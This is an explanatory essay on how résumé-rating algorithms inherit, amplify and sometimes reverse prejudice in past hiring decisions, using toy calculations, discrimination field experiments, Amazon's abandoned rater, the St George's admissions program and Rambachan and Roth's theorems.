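# How predictive algorithms learn, enlarge and repeat the prejudice in their training data: the case of résumé rating

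## How a model learns to rate résumés from past decisions

A résumé-rating model is a computer program that has learned from examples to give each résumé a score or a yes-or-no recommendation. The examples are usually earlier applicants and a record of what happened to them. Employers use these models because a popular vacancy can attract thousands of applications, more than recruiters can read.

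Past hiring decisions may have been prejudiced. A program trained on them can learn the prejudice and apply it to every later applicant, although nobody wrote a rule about sex or race and perhaps nobody at the company knows the prejudice is there. The best-known case is Amazon's résumé rater, which ranked men above women. Amazon worked on it from 2014 to 2017 and then abandoned it.

### A small example

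Suppose a company has kept records on 400 people who applied for the same job. To keep things simple, the only facts recorded about each résumé are whether it lists a certain professional certificate and whether it lists softball, which in this example is almost entirely a women's sport. The records also show how many of the applicants the company's recruiters interviewed.

| Certificate | Softball | Applicants | Interviewed |
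|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 100 | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 40 |
| No | No | 100 | 30 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 10 |

These records are the training data, the past examples the model learns from. The certificate and the softball are features, pieces of input the model may use. The label is what the model has to predict for each example, here whether a recruiter interviewed the person. A real model would have far more features, often the individual words on the résumé, but the procedure is much the same.

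A simple model starts every applicant at the same base value and adds or subtracts a fixed weight for each feature of the résumé. To train it, a program begins with a guess, such as zero for the base and every weight, and computes a score for each of the 400 people. To measure the error, it counts an interview as 1 and no interview as 0, subtracts the score, squares the difference and adds up the 400 results. With everything at zero, the total error is 140, one for each person the recruiters interviewed. The program then shifts the base and weights a little in whatever direction lowers the total, and repeats this until no shift helps. On these records it ends with a base of 0.30, weights of 0.30 for the certificate and -0.20 for softball, and a total error of 78.

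Suppose a new applicant has the certificate and plays softball. Her score is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.40, which can be read as the estimated chance that the old recruiters would have interviewed her. If the company sets a cutoff of 0.50, no recruiter will look at her résumé. An applicant who has the same certificate but doesn't play softball scores 0.60 and goes forward.

Softball lowered her rating because past recruiters had interviewed softball players less often, with or without the certificate. The company never specified that softball matters or that women play it. It only instructed the program to match past outcomes. Suppose the recruiters interviewed fewer softball players because they preferred men. The data contain the pattern but not the reason for it. If softball is taken out of the model, the best remaining weights leave a total error of 82 instead of 78, so the penalty makes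 the model more accurate by the only standard the company supplied. Softball is a proxy here, a feature that reveals group membership without naming it.

Commercial systems have the same parts. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a hiring-software company that rates people on how they play a set of online games rather than on their résumés. For each client and role, pymetrics trained a model on gameplay features, using at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it did not recommend 41.8% of applications on average. In effect, such a model rates applicants on how closely their play resembles that of the client's current employees, and the client influences it mainly by choosing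 which employees to include. If prejudice shaped who was hired, the model can learn it, although pymetrics also tries to remove bias from each model it builds.

### Reproduction, amplification and perpetuation

People often use the phrase "amplify bias" for three different outcomes of hiring models. We can illustrate them with the 400 applicants, assuming that the same mix of people applies again.

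- Reproduction means that the model's output shows the same disparity as its training data. The recruiters interviewed 45% of applicants without softball and 25% of those with it, and the model's average scores for the two groups are 0.45 and 0.25.
- Amplification means that the output shows a larger disparity than the training data. With the cutoff at 0.50, the model passes 50% of applicants without softball and 0% of those with it, so a gap of 20 percentage points has become a gap of 50.
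- Perpetuation means that the disparity outlasts whatever caused it. The recruiters who preferred men retire, and softball still costs next year's applicants 0.20; if the company retrains the model on its own selections, the penalty grows to 0.50.

The same weights reproduced the gap in the scores and amplified it in the decisions. A claim that a model reproduces or amplifies a gap is therefore incomplete unless the person making it says which output was measured and what it was compared with.

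### Disparity and prejudice

A disparity, meaning a measured difference in outcomes between groups, does not by itself prove prejudice. Recruiters might ignore sex entirely and interview 60% of applicants who have a particular certificate and 30% of those who don't. If 80% of the men and 40% of the women have it, they will interview 54% of the men and 42% of the women. Whether that gap is objectionable depends on whether the job really needs the certificate, and perhaps on why fewer women have it. Prejudice can also exist without a disparity. If half the managers in a company favor men and half favor women, their decisions may show no difference between the groups.

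Researchers who work from employment records struggle to tell these situations apart because they know less about each applicant than the employer did. Any gap they find could come from something only the employer saw, as Bertrand and Mullainathan noted in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004).

A field experiment can measure prejudice in hiring. Researchers invent applicants, put names on their résumés at random, send the résumés to real employers and count the replies. Because chance decides whether a résumé carries a Black-sounding or a white-sounding name, a systematic difference in replies can only come from the name. Prejudice here means that employers treat the same résumé worse when it signals a particular group.

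Such an experiment cannot show whether an employer dislikes a group or is guessing about the group's productivity, as Galos and Coppock (2023) point out in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*. This makes no difference to a program that learns from the decisions, because the label records only the decision.

### Race in human hiring

In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctive first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and used a street survey to check that people associated the names with the intended race. Most advertisements received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and one résumé in each pair had a Black-sounding name.

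Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The gap of 3.2 percentage points means that white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, about the same increase as that associated with eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé also helped white-sounding applicants more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5% to 10.8%, while the rate for Black-sounding names rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. I think the second result is more awkward for anyone who wants to train a model on such decisions.

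A program with enough features to tell the two sets of names apart could learn to give the same credential less weight on some résumés than on others.

The paper lists several limits of the experiment. A callback is only the first step toward a job, some employers may not have noticed the names, and many people find work through acquaintances rather than advertisements. The gap also came from a minority of employers. For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. Applicants with white-sounding names did better at 111 advertisements, and those with Black-sounding names did better at 46.

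Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large US companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name in each pair. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white-sounding names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names.

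Later papers disagree about the size of this gap, but the figure to use is 2.1 percentage points, which Kline and colleagues report as their average effect after adjusting for the other details on the résumés. The unadjusted difference is 2.0. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also gives 2.1. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 and describes it as the gap within employers after controls for employer and occupation. Kline and colleagues do report 1.6, but for other quantities, including the racial gap for a baseline applicant (a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on the résumé) and an estimate of how much the gap varies from company to company. Controls for employer and occupation should hardly change the average, because nearly every job received equal numbers of résumés with each kind of name.

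A gap of 2.1 percentage points is about 9% of the Black contact rate, far below the 50% in the earlier experiment. Much of that difference arises because these employers contacted about a quarter of all applicants, roughly three times the earlier rate, and the same gap is a smaller percentage of a higher rate. In percentage points, the gaps are closer, at 2.1 here and 3.2 in the earlier experiment.

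The gap also varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The worst fifth of companies accounted for almost half of the contacts that applicants with Black-sounding names lost. Two employers who train the same kind of model on their own past decisions could therefore get models with quite different amounts of prejudice, or hardly any in one case.

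Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies. Software rather than people may have produced some of these results, since 83 of the 108 companies ran their hiring sites through an outside provider, but the gap varied by only 0.6 points across providers.

### Sex in human hiring

The same experiment found almost no average difference between male and female names, although some companies favored men and others favored women. The gap between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, larger than that of the racial gap. Employers tended to favor women for jobs that involve customers and men for manual jobs.

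Other experiments fit this picture. Galos and Coppock reanalyzed 57 from around the world and sorted the results by the share of women in each occupation. In their fitted line, the effect of a female name rises from −3 percentage points in an occupation with no women to +5 in one with only women, crossing zero at about 37% women. Single experiments are usually too small to detect this slope, which helps explain why the literature long looked contradictory.

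Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 US experiments with 243,202 applications and likewise found no significant difference overall between men and women. The share of women in an occupation predicted which sex did better, but skill level, pay and prestige did not. Men applying for nursing jobs received callbacks at a little under half the rate of women. Estimates for engineering leaned toward men but were too imprecise to be conclusive, and the estimated differences in information technology were close to zero.

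The evidence on how much prejudice against women remains in male-dominated jobs is less clear than the fitted line suggests. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer et al., 2023) reviewed 85 field experiments spanning 44 years and found that the preference for men in male-typed and mixed jobs had disappeared from 2009 onward, and if anything slightly reversed, while the preference for women in female-typed jobs had not changed. In Sweden, *Gender discrimination in hiring* (Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna, 2021) found a 52% relative advantage for women in female-dominated occupations and no clear difference elsewhere. The evidence of prejudice is therefore stronger for men in female-dominated jobs than for women in male-dominated ones. But a model learns from all the years in its training data, so one trained on an employer's long records may learn the preferences of an earlier period.

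A check that compares all men with all women would miss how the effect of gender differs by race. Park and Oh found that the advantage in female-dominated jobs went to white women and did not show up for Black women, though the estimates for Black applicants are imprecise. Similarly, Kline and colleagues found that a female name slightly raised the contact rate for white applicants and slightly lowered it for Black applicants.

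### How many employers use such models

Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants. This figure, taken from earlier work, covers hiring algorithms of every kind, so the share of employers with a résumé rater that learned from past decisions is presumably lower. Their own data show that pymetrics alone scored about 4.2 million applications for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

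## Amazon's résumé-rating project, 2014 to 2017

Amazon built its résumé rater for its own hiring and appears never to have published a description of it. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from one news report, Jeffrey Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which Reuters published on October 10, 2018. Five people familiar with the project spoke to Dastin on condition of anonymity.

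### What the team built

Amazon began the project in 2014, when it was about to hire on a very large scale. Its worldwide workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the time of Dastin's report, to 575,700. The company set up a team in its Edinburgh engineering office that grew to about a dozen people. One of Dastin's sources said the hope was that recruiters would feed in 100 résumés, the program would pick the top five, and Amazon would hire those candidates.

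The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. If each model had a separate weight for every term, there were 25 million weights in total, far more than a dozen people could read through. The models learned from résumés submitted to Amazon over a ten-year period, most of them from men. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon's website.

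By 2015 the company had realized that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalized résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges, which the sources didn't name. They gave little weight to coding and other skills that most IT applicants have, and favored verbs that appear more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The evidence about the verbs is weaker because only one person told Dastin about them.

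The low weight on coding skills makes sense if nearly every applicant for a programming job lists the same languages. Those languages would then do little to separate the applicants a company wanted from the ones it didn't, so a model would have to rely on more incidental words.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but the sources said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. This is a general weakness of deleting terms.

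The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which the sources blamed on problems with the underlying data. The results were almost random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a much reduced version of the software for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. One source said a new team in Edinburgh was going to try again, this time with a focus on diversity.

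A program can lower the rating of every résumé that mentions a women's club and also be nearly useless at finding good engineers. The program's weakness at finding engineers makes Amazon's decision to abandon it less instructive than people often assume, because the company never had to decide whether to give up a rater that worked well apart from its treatment of women.

### How far to trust the account

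Dastin cites no internal documents, and readers cannot tell how close each of the five people was to the work. But Amazon has not publicly denied that the models penalized these terms. It declined to comment on the technology's problems. In an early version of the story, which survives as Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), the company added only that it was committed to workplace diversity and equality. In a later version, Amazon also said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

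The sources had told Dastin that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters looked at the recommendations, and it didn't elaborate. The sources' account and Amazon's statement could both be true, depending on what Amazon meant by "evaluate". The report describes the project partly as a way to review applicants' résumés and partly as a way to search the web for people worth recruiting. If a recruiter found someone through the tool and then judged that person in the usual way, Amazon might not count that as using the tool to evaluate candidates.

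No public evidence shows that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool, but it remains possible, since a recruiter who looks at a ranking may pay less attention to the people near the bottom.

A source at Amazon told The Verge that the program had run only in trials, that Amazon dropped it for several reasons, and that the gender bias was "eventually fixed". Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) also described a trial that never reached a larger group, and listed a lack of strong candidates among the reasons for ending it. The claim that the bias was fixed is hard to reconcile with what Dastin's sources said, unless it means only that the team neutralized the terms it knew about. Amazon has released no test results that would settle the matter.

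Amazon has since described its newer hiring tools on its website. For some types of roles, a model picks out applicants who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés, and recruiters review everyone else. The company says it checks, before and after launch, that its tools benefit demographic groups similarly, but it gives no figures and does not mention the earlier project. In October 2025 it was still recruiting engineers in Edinburgh to build hiring technology (*Machine Learning Engineer II, Intelligent Talent Acquisition*, 2025). No member of the original team seems to have given a public account of the earlier project under their own name.

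### Retellings that go too far

Some later accounts go further than the Reuters report, often while citing no other source. *Automating Discrimination* (Andrews and Bucher 2023), a law review article, says that the algorithm rejected applicants who used the term "women" anywhere, along with those who went to all-women's colleges. The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* also describes a tool that "rejected women applicants". Dastin reported that the tool gave applicants lower ratings, not that it rejected them, and that it did so for graduates of two all-women's colleges, not all of them. As far as anyone outside Amazon knows, a woman with one of these terms on her résumé might still have received five stars.

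Andrews and Bucher also write that the engineers gave up "after 500 attempts", and Gizmodo reported 500 iterations in which the team couldn't stop the tool from discriminating. Both mistake the 500 models, which covered different jobs and places, for 500 attempts at a repair. That many failed repairs would be strong evidence that a prejudice of this kind is almost impossible to remove. Dastin reports only that Amazon edited the programs and that the people involved weren't sure the edits were enough. Fortune (2018) overstated this, writing that the team decided it was impossible to stop the system from discriminating in new ways. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) was more careful and gave the shortage of useful candidates as part of the reason Amazon disbanded the team.

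Later accounts have also changed the dates. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says Amazon canceled the project after a year. The company noticed the problem at roughly that point, but the team lasted until about the start of 2017. The title of Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* suggests three years of regular use, which nobody has reported. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) adds that the model associated non-white people with a lack of success, but the Reuters report doesn't mention how the tool treated race.

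### What remains unknown

The most important missing fact is the label, meaning the outcome the models were supposed to predict. Dastin writes that the models learned by observing patterns in past résumés but doesn't say what the label was. It could have been whether a person got an interview, got a job offer, received a good performance review, or simply was already on Amazon's staff. The choice of label can change a model's ratings a great deal.

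Nobody has published the size of the gap either. The report includes no average rating for men or women and no count of how many of the 500 models penalized "women's", so the penalty might have been a tenth of a star or two stars.

It is also unclear whether the tool was worse than Amazon's human recruiters. Determining whether it reproduced or amplified the prejudice in its training data would require comparing its ratings with the outcomes in that data, and neither set of figures is public. The available facts support only the narrower claim that some of the models lowered the ratings of résumés with certain signs that the candidate was a woman.

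Later writers have made their own assumptions about the label, and they disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the tool learned that "women's" predicted rejection, which implies that the training data included rejected applicants. The Spoke's *Is AI Sexist?* similarly says that Amazon had not hired women and that the program learned from that. But Goodman writes that the team fed the software the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers and that it looked for similar ones. The White House version also describes a tool that learned from a company's employees.

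A shortage of women among the applicants affects a model differently from a lower chance of success for the women who apply. Dastin's explanation, that most of the résumés came from men, concerns only the shortage. People often repeat it as though it were sufficient. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), for instance, gives the underrepresentation of women in technical roles as an example of past discriminatory practices. Simple arithmetic shows how the two effects differ.

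### Toy calculation A: past hires and rejections

The numbers here are invented, and the model has only one feature, the word "women's". In the earlier example with 400 applicants, the model added its weights directly to a score. Programs that predict a yes or a no often add their weights to the logarithm of the odds instead. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. A negative weight lowers the chance of a yes, and a weight of zero does not change it.

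Suppose an employer has records of 800 men and 200 women who applied for a job. It hired 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The word "women's" appears on a quarter of the women's résumés and none of the men's, and the employer hired women with and without the word at the same rate. Each applicant's label is whether the employer hired them.

| Résumé | Applicants | Hired | Rejected | Hire rate |
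|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "women's" | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Does not contain it | 950 | 270 | 680 | 28.4% |

The odds of a hire are 10/40, or 0.25, for résumés with the word "women's" and 270/680, or about 0.397, for those without it. The word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio 0.25/0.397, which is about −0.46. If the rest of a woman's résumé would give her an even chance, the word reduces it to 39%.

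Now suppose the employer had also hired 30% of the women. The hire rate would be 30% with or without the word, so the weight would be zero, whether the records contained 20 women, 200 or 500. A model trained on hires and rejections learns from differences in the hire rate, and a small group can have the same rate as a large one.

The penalty comes from women's lower hire rate, and the shortage of women makes it larger. With 500 men and 500 women and the original hire rates of 30% for men and 20% for women, the weight is about −0.33 instead of −0.46. The penalty is smaller because more of the résumés without the word belong to women, whose lower hire rate pulls down the average for that group.

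In a small set of records, chance can produce a penalty even if the employer treats everyone equally. If each of the 50 applicants with the word had a 30% chance of being hired, the employer would still hire ten or fewer of them about 8% of the time. Amazon divided its work among 500 models, and some may have had few résumés with the word. However, chance should produce bonuses about as often as penalties, so it doesn't easily explain why the scores for the word, the two colleges and the verbs all favored men. But people recalling a failed project may remember mainly the terms that fit the story.

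The calculation also shows why the penalty on one word is a poor guide to the total gap. Using only this word, the model predicts a 20% chance for the 50 women who use it and 28.4% for everyone else, including the other 150 women. The average prediction is 26.3% for women and 28.4% for men, a gap of about 2 percentage points, compared with 10 in the employer's decisions. A model with 50,000 terms could reproduce much more of the employer's gap. Still, a model can penalize "women's" and, on average, rate women more favorably than the recruiters it learned from did.

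### Toy calculation B: current employees and an outside pool

Suppose instead that the employer trains a model to distinguish its current employees from a wider pool of people. Women make up 20% of the employees and half of the pool. As before, a quarter of women's résumés contain the word "women's" and none of the men's do. The word therefore appears on 5% of the employees' résumés and 12.5% of those in the pool.

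The odds that a résumé contains the word are 0.05/0.95 among employees and 0.125/0.875 in the pool. The first divided by the second is about 0.37, and the weight is the natural logarithm of that, −1.00. The weight is the same whether one compares the odds of having the word or the odds of being an employee. The penalty is therefore about twice as large as in the first calculation, and a 50% chance falls to 27%.

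This can happen without a prejudiced decision. The employer could have hired men and women at the same rate from applicants who were 80% men, and then compared its staff with a pool that had many more women. That share is realistic for technical jobs. Dastin notes that Amazon did not disclose the balance of men and women in its technical workforce, but Andrews and Bucher cite figures from the same Reuters report for four other companies. Men held 81% of technical jobs at Microsoft, 79% at Google, 78% at Facebook and 77% at Apple.

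Real companies do train models this way, as pymetrics did when it compared its clients' employees with random profiles.

Here too, the penalty comes from the difference between the two groups, not from the number of men alone. If the pool were also 80% men, the word would appear on 5% of the résumés in both groups and its weight would be zero. If the pool were 70% men, the weight would be about −0.43.

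The same arithmetic can produce a preference for certain verbs. Suppose "executed" appears on 40% of men's résumés and 20% of women's. Taken alone, it gets a weight of about +0.07 from the hires and rejections in calculation A, and about +0.27 from the comparison of employees with a half-female pool. These weights are closer to zero than those for "women's" because many women use the verb and many men don't. But a résumé contains hundreds of words, so small preferences can add up.

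### Which explanations the facts leave open

Amazon's models may have learned from skewed decisions. They may have been trained to predict which applicants Amazon had interviewed or hired. In that case, they would likely penalize the word "women's" if Amazon had chosen women less often than men with otherwise similar résumés. Prejudice could have caused that gap, but so could a difference in qualifications that the 50,000 terms didn't capture. If the terms had captured the difference, the models could have weighted those terms directly and relied less on "women's".

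The experiments on human hiring don't show whether Amazon's recruiters were prejudiced. Park and Oh found differences close to zero in information technology, but Kline and colleagues found large variation from company to company. The period also matters, because Schaerer and colleagues found in their review that a preference for men in male-typed jobs disappeared only from 2009 onward. If the ten years of résumés ended when Amazon's project began, they went back to about 2004.

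The models may instead have learned from a skewed comparison, as Goodman's description would suggest. This is plausible because the team wanted to find candidates on the web, and a program that does this has to distinguish promising people from a very broad pool. However, the team probably did not compare Amazon's engineers with the general public. In that comparison, the ability to write code would have been one of the best signs of an engineer, yet Dastin reports that the models gave it little weight. Any outside pool was therefore probably made up mostly of other technical people, and such a pool is unlikely to have been half women. A smaller difference in the share of women between the two groups could still have produced a penalty.

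Both causes could have operated at once, and chance may have added to the penalty in some of the 500 models. No one can tell from the public facts which of these explanations is correct.

The usual explanation is incomplete. In either calculation, a mostly male set of résumés produces a systematic penalty only if women also succeeded less often or the comparison group contained more women. The main exception would be a program that had no outcomes to learn from and rated each résumé on its resemblance to the typical past one. Then the word "women's" would count against an applicant because few earlier applicants had used it, but so would any other rare word, and common coding skills would count in an applicant's favor. That doesn't match what the sources described.

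If the comparison was the problem, Amazon could have removed the penalty by comparing the people it hired with the people who had applied, provided that men and women had succeeded at the same rate. If recruiters' decisions were skewed, that change would have left the penalty in place, and the team would have needed a label that depended less on those decisions.

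## Choosing what the model predicts

An employer's records usually contain several outcomes that could serve as the label. They may show whether a recruiter picked the applicant for an interview, whether the applicant passed it, whether the company hired them, and how a manager later rated their work. The later outcomes are closer to what the employer wants to know, but they are available for far fewer applicants.

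*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes one large US company that received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Out of every 1,000 applicants, the company interviewed about 54, made offers to 11 and hired 6.

| Label | Applicants per 1,000 with a known outcome | Whose judgment it records |
|---|---|---|
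| Picked for an interview | 1,000 | Recruiters |
| Received an offer after an interview | 54 | Interviewers |
| Joined the company after an interview | 54 | Interviewers and the applicant |
| Rated well on the job | 6 at most | Managers |

Recruiters make a decision about every applicant, and the employer knows it almost at once. That decision is a reasonable label if the employer is happy with its recruiters and only wants the work done faster. But the model will also copy any prejudice in the recruiters' decisions, as in the softball example.

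Interviewers at this company learned more about applicants than recruiters did. Recruiters saw only what applicants had submitted online, while interviewers tested job skills with business problems and later graded each candidate on a rubric. But the rubric included cultural fit, and an interviewer who dislikes a group can easily give its members low marks for that.

A hire also depends on whether the applicant accepts the offer, and only about half of this company's offers led to a hire. If women turn down offers more often than men, perhaps because they have better ones, a model that predicts hires will rate women lower even though the interviewers wanted them. Predicting offers instead avoids this problem, and Li and colleagues got similar results with both.

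Most employers ultimately care about job performance, but it takes months or years to observe, and the usual measure of it is a manager's opinion. Li and colleagues cite research in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential. Sales figures and other counts depend less on opinion, but many jobs have none, and a manager can still skew sales figures by giving women the poorer territories.

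Li and colleagues also had performance ratings and promotions for a small number of hires. A model that predicted hiring seemed to track these outcomes better than a model that imitated recruiters, although the researchers consider this evidence only suggestive.

### Copying a selection panel

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London let a computer program decide which applicants to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, studied how the staff chose among applicants and wrote the program to imitate them. By 1979, after some adjustment, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it did all the initial selection. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted in the AI Incident Database, describes the case. Franglen did by hand roughly what a training program does automatically,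 using the panel's gradings as labels.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, an official inquiry found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost 3 points on average.

The inquiry began because Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, happened to walk past an open office door in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls seeing an administrator using the program and asking him to enter one applicant as a white man. The applicant scored 19, which was good enough for an interview. Entered as a non-white woman, the same applicant scored 37, which meant rejection. Higher scores were evidently worse, although IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off.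 The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties, which lends some support to an account Collier published 34 years after the event.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were true, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. It later offered places to three people it had rejected.

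Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what the panel already did. They add that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Schools that relied on human judgment may well have treated applicants worse, but an investigator could not test them by running a program twice on the same applicant.

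The school trusted the program mainly because its results closely matched the panel's. This was a poor reason, because a perfect copy of a prejudiced panel would match even better. The overall match is also a poor way to detect penalties that change the result for perhaps 3% of applicants.

### Inheriting prejudice and reversing it

The St George's case fits the saying "bias in, bias out". Whether the saying holds for other models depends on the label, as Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed. Their argument starts from three assumptions about the past decisions. The paper presents them through police searches and then extends them to hiring, where they look like this:

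- Selective labels: the employer knows how people performed only if an earlier decision-maker hired them. Nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, unless the employer deliberately tries some of them out.
- A prejudiced decision-maker: the hiring manager predicts performance well but demands a higher prediction from applicants in one group.
- Unrecorded information: the manager notices something relevant to performance that never enters the data, such as how clearly the applicant explained a past project.

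In symbols, let Y be an applicant's performance, X the recorded features and U the unrecorded information. Let R be 1 for the disfavored group and 0 for everyone else. The manager hires an applicant when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR.

The left side is the performance the manager expects, given everything the manager can see. The ordinary threshold is c, and τ (tau) is how much higher the threshold is for the disfavored group. An unprejudiced manager has a τ of zero.

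Suppose the builder trains a model on all applicants to predict whether the manager hired them. When τ is higher, the manager hires fewer people from the disfavored group with any given set of recorded features. The model inherits this prejudice, in that its predictions for that group also fall or at best stay the same (the paper's Theorem 2).

Now suppose the builder trains the model only on people who were hired, and it predicts their performance. Members of the disfavored group were held to a higher standard, so those who were hired have stronger unrecorded qualities than other hires with the same recorded features. Because the training data omit those qualities but show that hires from this group did unusually well for their résumés, the model predicts better performance for the whole group. By Theorem 1, raising τ never lowers these predictions and doesn't change the predictions for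 everyone else. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

The theorem compares a model trained on more prejudiced decisions with one trained on less prejudiced ones. Its name can mislead, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the disfavored group will get the higher scores.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for the same kind of job. Ability follows the same normal distribution (bell curve) in both groups, and job performance depends only on ability. Recruiters judge ability perfectly from unrecorded conversations, but they hire the top 30% of the men and only the top 20% of the women. For simplicity, sex is the only feature in the data.

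A model that predicts the recruiters' decision reproduces their prejudice exactly, giving each man a 30% chance and each woman a 20% chance.

For a model of performance among those hired, we need the average ability of each group of hires. The average for the top slice of a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share of people above it. For men, 30% are above a cutoff of 0.52, where the height is 0.348, so the average is 0.348/0.30, or 1.16. For women, 20% are above a cutoff of 0.84, where the height is 0.280, so the average is 0.280/0.20, or 1.40. The model therefore scores women 0.24 standard deviations higher than men, although the two groups of applicants are equally able.

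A builder might also combine the two labels, counting an applicant as a success only if the company hired them and they did well. Everyone else, including every rejected applicant, counts as a failure. Suppose that doing well requires ability in the top quarter, which 250 men and 250 women have. The recruiters hired all 250 of those men and 50 weaker men, but only 200 of those women.

| What the model predicts | Training examples | Men | Women |
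|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters hired the applicant | All applicants | 30% | 20% |
| The applicant did well | Hires only | 83% | 100% |
| Recruiters hired the applicant, who did well | All applicants | 25% | 20% |

The correct figure is 25% for both groups. With the combined label, the 50 able women whom recruiters turned away count as failures in the data, so the model again rates women lower. Rambachan and Roth prove the general version as Theorem 3. This label is easy to choose by accident, since a spreadsheet's "successful hire" column will often have a zero for everyone the company rejected.

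Reversing the prejudice doesn't correct it. In the example, the model predicts that the average woman will perform 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, when the true figure is zero. It also overrates men, but by less, so an employer who hired the highest scorers would pass over men for women who are no better. Conversely, if a company lowered its bar to hire more women, a model trained on its hires' performance could rate women lower as a result.

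Rambachan and Roth checked their mathematical results with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the unrecorded information. They then hid different sets of searches to simulate officers with more or less prejudice against African Americans. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model that predicted contraband among the people searched put fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or counted everyone unsearched as carrying nothing, put more of them there. These findings agree with the mathematics, though the test combined real records with simulated prejudice.

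Which label is more profitable for an employer depends on how prejudiced the earlier decision-maker was. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares two basic options for applicants from a disfavored group, predicting whether they would be hired and predicting whether they are qualified, based on past hires. Predicting qualification earns the employer more until the earlier prejudice reaches a certain level, above which copying the hiring decisions earns more. A likely reason is that a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional members of the group, so a model trained on those hires greatly overestimates the group's other applicants.

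### When reversal fails

Rambachan and Roth assume that the employer measures performance without prejudice. In the example, a fairly modest prejudice in the ratings would undo the reversal. If managers rate every woman 0.24 standard deviations too low, hired men and women have the same average rating. If they rate every woman 0.40 too low, the women's average falls to 1.00 against the men's 1.16, and the model scores women lower. A company that is prejudiced when it hires might easily be prejudiced when it rates performance too.

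The example also assumes that recruiters judge ability perfectly, which no recruiter does. Suppose the correlation between their impressions and ability is only 0.3. The average ability of the people they hire then shrinks in proportion, to 0.35 for men and 0.42 for women. The gap is now 0.07, so an even smaller prejudice in the ratings would cancel it. If recruiters' impressions had nothing to do with ability, there would be no gap.

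The reversal also does not occur if the data contain everything relevant that the manager noticed. The higher bar still keeps some women out of the training data, but those who remain perform as one would predict from their recorded features.

Recruiters at the company that Li and colleagues studied seem to have added little beyond what was in the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting quality that the data missed, applicants who passed a strict recruiter should have done better in the interviews that followed than those who passed a lenient one, but they did not.

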